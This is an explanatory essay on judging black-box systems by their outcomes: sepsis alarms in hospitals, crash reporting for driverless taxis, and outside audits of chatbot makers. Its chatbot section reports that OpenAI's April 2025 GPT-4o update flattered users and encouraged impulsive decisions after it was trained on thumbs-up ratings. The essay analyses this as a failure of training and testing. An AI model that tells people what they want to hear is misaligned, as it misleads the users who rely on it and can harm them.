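Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study from April 2026, attributes 1.7 million US adult hospital stays a year to sepsis and links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Early signs such as fever and a fast pulse are also common in milder illnesses, and doctors can't give everyone antibiotics just in case, because the drugs have side effects.

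Epic Systems makes software that hospitals use to keep patients' records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses data already in the record to give each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts staff. The first version was a weighted sum, much like the spam filter described earlier, so it was a black box mainly because Epic kept it proprietary.

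Hospitals could adopt the alarm easily because it ran inside software they already used. They had Epic's own test results but no large independent study. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that many hospitals adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Similarly, when the California Department of Justice (2026) asked hospitals about bias in software they had bought, many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that its tools were ethical and unbiased.

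### The 2021 test

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* in 2021. They compared the model's scores with what happened during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

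| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the alarm catches. The share of correct alerts, which doctors call the *positive predictive value*, tells a nurse how likely an alert is to be right:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{843}{2552} \approx 33\%, \qquad \text{share of correct alerts} = \frac{843}{6971} \approx 12\%$$

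The alarm missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. It caught 843 cases, still more than the roughly 460 that 6,971 randomly assigned alerts would have caught. But doctors had already recognised most of those 843 cases. Only 183 of the patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find one such patient.

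Epic had reported its results as an *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Epic's figures were 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The complaint about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more patients, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The point about tuning is better, but it also means that a hospital could not count on getting Epic's published results without tuning the model first.

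Epic's figures may have been accurate for the hospitals where it measured them. When Wong and colleagues later tested the first version in four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. They suggest that it did badly elsewhere partly because it counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows her order looks like a success in the data but gives her no new information.

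### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than a weighted sum. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. At each health system, the researchers set the threshold so that the alarm would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they counted, then looked at what that required:

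| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Correct alerts | Median warning before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. The new model beat the old one at all four places. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the old model's alerts were correct. The researchers also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which the new model performed unusually badly.

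Most alerts are still false, and the AUC makes the alarm look more useful than it is on a ward. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays. They got an AUC of 0.86 by the usual method, which keeps only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. But someone who stays two weeks gets more than 1,300 scores, and a nurse cannot know which will be the highest. When the researchers judged every score separately, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of warnings that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%.

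The data may also make the alarm look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if they had organ damage and their doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture to check for infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new model arrived, so this effect was probably small. But if nobody treated a patient's sepsis, it would not count as a missed case, because the records would not show it.

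The study was not designed to measure whether the new alarm saves lives. That depends partly on what staff do with a warning. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in an emergency department, where a warning system that also alerted pharmacists got antibiotics to patients sooner. An alarm that is often wrong can still help if someone has time to check each alert.

### Why one hospital's results may not hold in another

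The share of correct alerts depends on how common sepsis is, even if the model works equally well everywhere. Suppose it catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 12% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 700 of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, it raises 420 correct alerts and 1,116 false ones, so 27% are correct. If only 200 of the 10,000 develop sepsis, it raises 120 correct alerts and 1,176 false ones, so 9% are correct.

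Sepsis risk is also harder to judge in some patients than in others. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis in the 2026 study but not the lowest share of correct alerts. Half its visits lasted about five hours or less, and many of those patients were presumably easy to recognise as low-risk. The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came from large specialist centres. More of their patients developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than sepsis that begins before arrival.

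Hospital routines also affect the results. The new model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is ready, so the researchers excluded patients who already had sepsis by then and had no count. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Including them lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the alarm caught from 60% to about 42%. No alarm could have given much warning of sepsis that began so early, but hospitals should know that the 60% figure leaves these cases out.

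A hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients, which researchers call local validation. Ideally, it runs the model for some months without showing staff the scores, which could influence treatment. It needs a definition of sepsis that does not rely on the model, and it should count only alerts that came before a doctor acted. It then chooses a threshold that produces no more alerts than its staff can handle. It should also check for groups the model may serve poorly despite a good average, as with the claimants whose names had two spellings, and test again after each update.

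A small hospital may not have enough patients to do this well. At a hospital with 5,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3%, a three-month test would include about 38 cases. If the alarm caught 60% of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 44% and 76%. Small hospitals therefore need results from similar hospitals, but only a handful of the organisations using the new model have published any. Epic could be required to share each customer's results with the others, without patients' details. This would help small hospitals more than another figure from Epic's own tests.

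### A model that predicted cost instead of need

An accurate prediction can also harm patients, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offered extra care. It predicted how much people's care would cost and did not measure how ill they were.

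Cost is a poor substitute for need when some people have trouble getting care. As the California Department of Justice explains in its summary of the study, Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to treatment, even when insured. The algorithm therefore gave them the same scores as healthier White patients. It did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions with actual bills would have found little wrong.

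The researchers found the bias because a large teaching hospital's data let them compare the scores with patients' diagnoses and test results. They calculated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They approached the developer, which confirmed the problem in its own national data. Together they worked on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, and it reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how much sicker Black patients were than White patients with the same score.

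To do this, they needed the scores, the medical records and a measure of illness that the developer had not chosen, but they did not have to follow the model's calculations. Hospitals could have learned from a vendor's description that the algorithm predicted cost, but only from the records could anyone learn how badly cost matched need and for which patients.

### The label that hospitals are about to lose

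Hospitals have had a right to a description of many predictive tools since January 2025. This right comes from a rule issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

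Software makers have to supply 31 facts about each predictive tool that comes with a certified product. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on this requirement, says the facts include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it was trained on and how well it performs. People in the field call this list a "model card" and compare it to the nutrition label on food.

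In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the model card, and it finalised the change on 26 October 2026. The new rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) notes that the rule also ends makers' duty to manage the tools' risks and keep the descriptions up to date. The expected $1.55 billion in savings comes from the whole rule, which cuts many other requirements, so we can't tell from that figure how much the model cards cost.

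ONC argued that clinicians lack the time or training to use model cards, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. It also said that research had not shown any benefit, that the requirement discouraged innovation, and that other companies selling similar tools did not have to comply. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the rule's changes in a statement that did not mention model cards.

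A hospital's purchasing and safety committees can read a model card before anyone uses the tool, as some commenters on the proposal pointed out, though ONC is surely right that few doctors read one while treating a patient. A large majority of commenters opposed removing the model card requirement. The lack of research is also weak evidence for removing it, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed dropping it. If it was unfair that some companies escaped the rule, ONC could have asked for a rule that covered them too.

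California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to oppose the change. Many hospitals had told his office that they struggled to make sure the tools they bought were fair and that vendors kept important information secret. The letter also cites a survey in which about 90% of some 150 members of the Coalition for Health AI rated transparency as important. That figure means little, since hardly anyone in such a group would call transparency unimportant. The hospitals' accounts of what they could not find out are better evidence. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector was asking the government in June for help evaluating AI tools.

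The model card can't replace a test, because if it had existed in 2018, Epic could have filled it in with its own AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. But a hospital reading the card might have noticed that the model used antibiotics as an input, or that it had no independent validation, and asked questions before switching it on.

Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may get them, but a small hospital has less power to insist. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some clinical software as medical devices, but it does not review many of the tools built into record systems.

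Federal law also forbids hospitals to discriminate through such tools. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and this will be harder without model cards. That search would have missed the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it did not use race as an input.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule a tool. It gives the example of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, which is testing AI that reviews requests for treatment before Medicare agrees to pay. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them, so people reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

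### What patients are told

The federal model card rule required makers to offer a "plain language description" to the software's users, meaning hospital staff, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule did not require hospitals to tell patients that software was scoring them every 15 minutes. State laws on telling patients about AI vary.

A notice would probably do little for someone with sepsis, who is too ill to compare alarms or choose another hospital. Testing the alarm helps her more. A notice is more useful to patients left out of an extra-care programme by a model's ranking, because they are often well enough to ask for a review. Without a notice, they may never learn that the programme exists, let alone that software ranked them too low for a place.

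## Driverless taxis and compulsory crash reports

In the United States, companies that run driverless taxis must report their crashes to the federal government, whereas hospitals have no general duty to report how often a sepsis alarm fails. Anyone can download the crash reports, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. These records make driverless taxis the strongest case for governing a black box by its results, as the reliabilists recommend. Alphabet's Waymo has far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after failing to tell regulators about the worst part of a crash.

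### Why the code does not show how a car will drive

A driverless car's software takes data from cameras, radar and lasers, identifies the objects around the car, predicts where each will go and chooses a path. Neural networks do much of this work, so no line of code specifies what the car will do when a child runs out from behind a van. Engineers also add explicit rules, but those rules depend on the networks' predictions.

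A fault in Waymo's cars shows why reading the rules is not enough. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in the bus's way, and drove past it while its red lights were still flashing. The rule about buses predated the update and had not caused this problem before.

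### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving in June 2021. Inside Global Tech (2021) puts the number of companies at 108, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing services. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, in force since 16 June 2025. For cars that drive themselves, the deadlines are:

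| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Damage above $1,000, or less if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |

Companies whose systems only assist a human driver have to report just the first group, and not crashes that qualify only because a vehicle was towed. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company isn't exempt if the software handed over control just before impact. It must also report a crash between other vehicles if someone alleges that its car contributed. A company can be fined $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

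The first version of NHTSA's Standing General Order gave companies 24 hours to report serious crashes. In 2023, NHTSA added a five-day deadline for less serious ones, as Walters and Watkins (2023) explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The 2025 version gives companies five days to report serious crashes and exempts some minor ones from reporting. A guide by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, says this version significantly eases some of the duties. The 2025 version also removed the zip code from the reporting form, but NHTSA restored it that September. The order runs until April 2028.

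The longer deadline probably does little harm, since a company can still report sooner. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked car, had minor injuries.

Other gaps in the reports matter more. The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA also found that companies had confused driverless systems with driver assistance, which makes some of the older data unreliable.

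### How many miles are enough

Even a dangerous car can go a long way without killing anyone. If $p$ is the chance of a death in any one mile, and each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest death rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

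$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three million miles without a death show only that a fleet's death rate is probably below one per million miles, which is about 90 times the rate for human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance a fleet would need to drive without a death to match them was

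$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Test drives therefore could not prove a car's safety before launch, at least as measured by deaths.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which would be almost enough if there had been no deaths. But at least one fatal crash has involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Hardly anyone would blame the Waymo, but the crash still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver did nothing wrong. One death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise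 the distance to about 578 million. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths on their own.

### Waymo's crash record

Crashes that injure people are much more common than fatal ones, so they give a clearer answer. Waymo's latest figures cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The last two columns follow from the published reductions:

| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes |
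|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 82% | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 1,024 | 183 |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance cannot explain the difference. Even if Waymo's true rate would normally produce nine over this distance, that would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers would have.

An earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, found similar results over 56.7 million miles. Its main findings, as reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, include 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The advantage has persisted as the mileage has grown almost fivefold, although the newer totals include the older miles.

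Any comparison between driverless taxis and human drivers depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers took police crash records and estimates of distance driven from the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also had to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Dividing crashes by total miles would make these drivers look twice as safe as they are when compared with a single company's fleet.

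People do not report every crash to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury-crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles is well below the human rate both with this correction (3.77) and without it (about 2.6). This matters because sceptics may distrust a correction that is based on a national estimate and favours Waymo. The correction does not apply to crashes counted by serious injury or airbag deployment.

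The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent-model cars. Claims are useful evidence because people have their own reasons to file them, though Waymo still supplied the mileage.

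Empty taxis give Waymo another small advantage, because they have no driver or passenger to injure. The airbag figures are a better test, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction is just as large. Waymo does less well at avoiding rear-end collisions. It had 88 that injured someone, compared with 169 expected of human drivers, but its page does not show how often the Waymo was behind.

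Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. That is a good reason not to assume the same result elsewhere, though it does not undermine the comparison on those roads.

Waymo also decides what its public page emphasises, and since June 2025 the page has concentrated on the most severe outcomes, according to Waymo (2025). Its downloadable files still include minor crashes. They also list federal crash report numbers, so outsiders can check Waymo's counts against the government's. For mileage, outsiders have to rely largely on the figures Waymo publishes voluntarily. Few other systems in everyday use allow even this much checking.

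### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

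Cruise's leaders and many of its staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when employees briefed several regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the employees had meant to rely on a video of the crash to inform the regulators. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order.

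California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software. It later paid $112,500 to settle with the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

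The fines came to about $2.1 million, very little for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm, because it could no longer carry passengers without a driver in its main market. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Omitting the dragging would not have changed Cruise's rate of crashes per mile, because the event counted as one injury crash either way. But the dragging was the part for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible, and only a truthful account of the crash could reveal it. That account is one of the three items that companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

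Cruise was caught because others also had information about the crash. A serious crash leaves a patient, a police report and often witnesses, and in this case several agencies were asking about the same video. Waymo's count of serious injuries is similarly fairly credible because its researchers check it against police reports. An outsider has much less evidence when a car scrapes a parked van at night and the company holds the only recording.

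### Faults that caused no crash

The order defines a crash as a physical impact. Driving past a school bus while children are getting off is dangerous, but if a taxi does this and hits nobody, the company does not have to report it under the order.

People outside Waymo brought the school-bus fault to public attention. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one case in September 2025, and that NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of a media report. Waymo's own monitoring also detected a case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

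Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It owned all the cars and had already changed their software, so none had to go back to a workshop. But the filing put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check. The Austin school district had counted 19 school bus violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed the update was sufficient.

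*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop.

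In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) says most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo had finished installing it.

Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. That is a reasonable comparison, but the recall report does not give the figures. School districts could help make the comparison properly, because many buses have cameras that film passing cars. Someone would need to divide the number of violations by the number of stopped buses encountered, for both human drivers and Waymo's cars.

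Waymo's crash comparison has a similar weakness because it covers only ordinary streets, although the company opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. Waymo paused those trips in May 2026 after cars drove into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such construction-zone incidents. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that freeway trips resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

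Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

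On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, covering all 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a regulator looking only at crashes would have had no reason to act. The DMV could act because it considered the danger to road workers and had the power to restrict the permit. California had strengthened its rules in April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the new rules include broader data reporting and new enforcement tools.

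### What an update does to the record

A human driver's record helps predict how they will drive next year because they will be much the same person. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are a weaker guide because a series of different programs drove them. The school-bus fault arrived in an update that reached thousands of cars within weeks.

Waymo pools its software versions because splitting the miles between them would weaken the statistics. It points out that safety researchers often group different products when studying technologies such as automatic braking, and that recent miles dominate its total because the fleet has grown. Both points are fair for judging whether Waymo has prevented injuries so far. For a new release, the company relies on its own tests and approval process, which the pooled record can support only indirectly.

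The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about eight weeks. The cars were driving roughly two million miles a week that autumn (NHTSA, 2025), so they covered some 16 million miles with it. If there were no deaths in that distance, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. People driving the same distance would have had only three or four crashes with serious injuries, so even a record of no such crashes would barely show that the release was safer than human drivers.

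Less serious injuries are frequent enough to show whether a single software release is more dangerous. At Waymo's overall rate, 16 million miles would produce about 11 injury crashes. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 21, an increase that would seldom happen by chance. Outsiders could look for such jumps if companies had to publish the software version in each crash report and the distance driven with each version. NHTSA would have to stop treating the version as a possible trade secret and start requiring the mileage. The same rule could require companies to report when their cars illegally pass school buses or enter closed lanes, which would probably reveal a bad update sooner than injuries would.

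## Chatbots and the outside assessment of their makers

An update can change a chatbot as suddenly as one changed Waymo's cars. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Users could notice the flattery that weekend, but outsiders know why OpenAI released the model only because the company chose to explain. Since then a few independent assessors have started working inside AI companies, mostly on terms the companies set.

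### Why OpenAI released a flattering model

In the last stage of training, a chatbot writes answers, software scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that its April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

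An invented example shows how this can happen. A user plans to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. One answer points out the risks and another calls her brave:

| | Main signal | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer gets the higher score when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

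Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 would leave the honest answer ahead, but at 0.4 training would favour flattery. OpenAI did not publish its real weights. It thought several changes had contributed, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test with a small number of users, and both sets of results looked good. Some of the experts OpenAI had talk to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over the experts' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

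The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. People who enjoy a compliment don't report it as a fault, and the ratings won't show it if the woman loses her savings a year later.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to take testers' impressions more seriously and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. These users can see whether OpenAI announces its updates, but not whether it listens to its testers.

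A notice would not have helped these users, who already knew they were talking to a machine.

### How much AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures what companies tell the public about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its testing, and 36 concern its use and effects. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 had submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers collected the information on the other six.

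The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. A middle group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36. Business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract, which probably explains part of the difference.

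Some of the fall comes from changes in the measurement. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new ones, including some on how companies acquire data and how people use the models. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. The 2025 Index also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and without them the average would be about 45. Every company submitted a report in 2024, but six did not in 2025. One of those six was Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, the most of any company.

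Some companies did become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to build its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not. A company that declines to fill in a report is also choosing to disclose less. But the Index is better evidence of how companies compared in 2025 than of how far transparency fell. No 2026 edition appears to have come out.

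The Index measures disclosure, so a company could score 100 and still have a dangerous chatbot. It gives one point each for disclosing water use and for disclosing which outsiders tested the model before release, although the second matters far more to someone deciding whether to rely on the model. One finding that bears directly on reliability is that no company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

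### What an assessor can learn from each kind of access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an assessor who can only send a model questions will miss too much. They distinguished this "black-box" access from "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to material such as documents, code and data. Interviews with staff can add things that nobody wrote down. The GPT-4o update shows the differences:

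| Access | What the assessor examines | What she could have learned about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Answers to her own questions | The model flatters people, at least in the cases she tried |
| Documents and logs | Test results, training records and past conversations | User ratings had become a training signal, and no required test measured flattery |
| Model internals | The weights and the activity inside the network | Which inputs trigger flattery, and perhaps what happens in the network when they do |
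| Staff | The accounts of people who built and tested the model | Some testers had doubts before the release |

Querying a chatbot reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to do something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. An assessor who holds 1,000 test conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing this happen, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen to about 50,000 of them every week. With access to logs, the assessor could search real conversations for cases, though the company would have to protect users' privacy.

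An assessor with access to the weights can search for harmful answers more efficiently, because she can calculate which changes to a question would push the model towards one, while an assessor without them has to guess. She can also train a copy a little further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Companies worry that the weights could leak, so Casper and colleagues suggested letting assessors work through a restricted interface or on secure computers at the company.

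Documents can show whether a company's public statements match what it knows. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in a public report on the risks of its models that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The public statement was compatible with this, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

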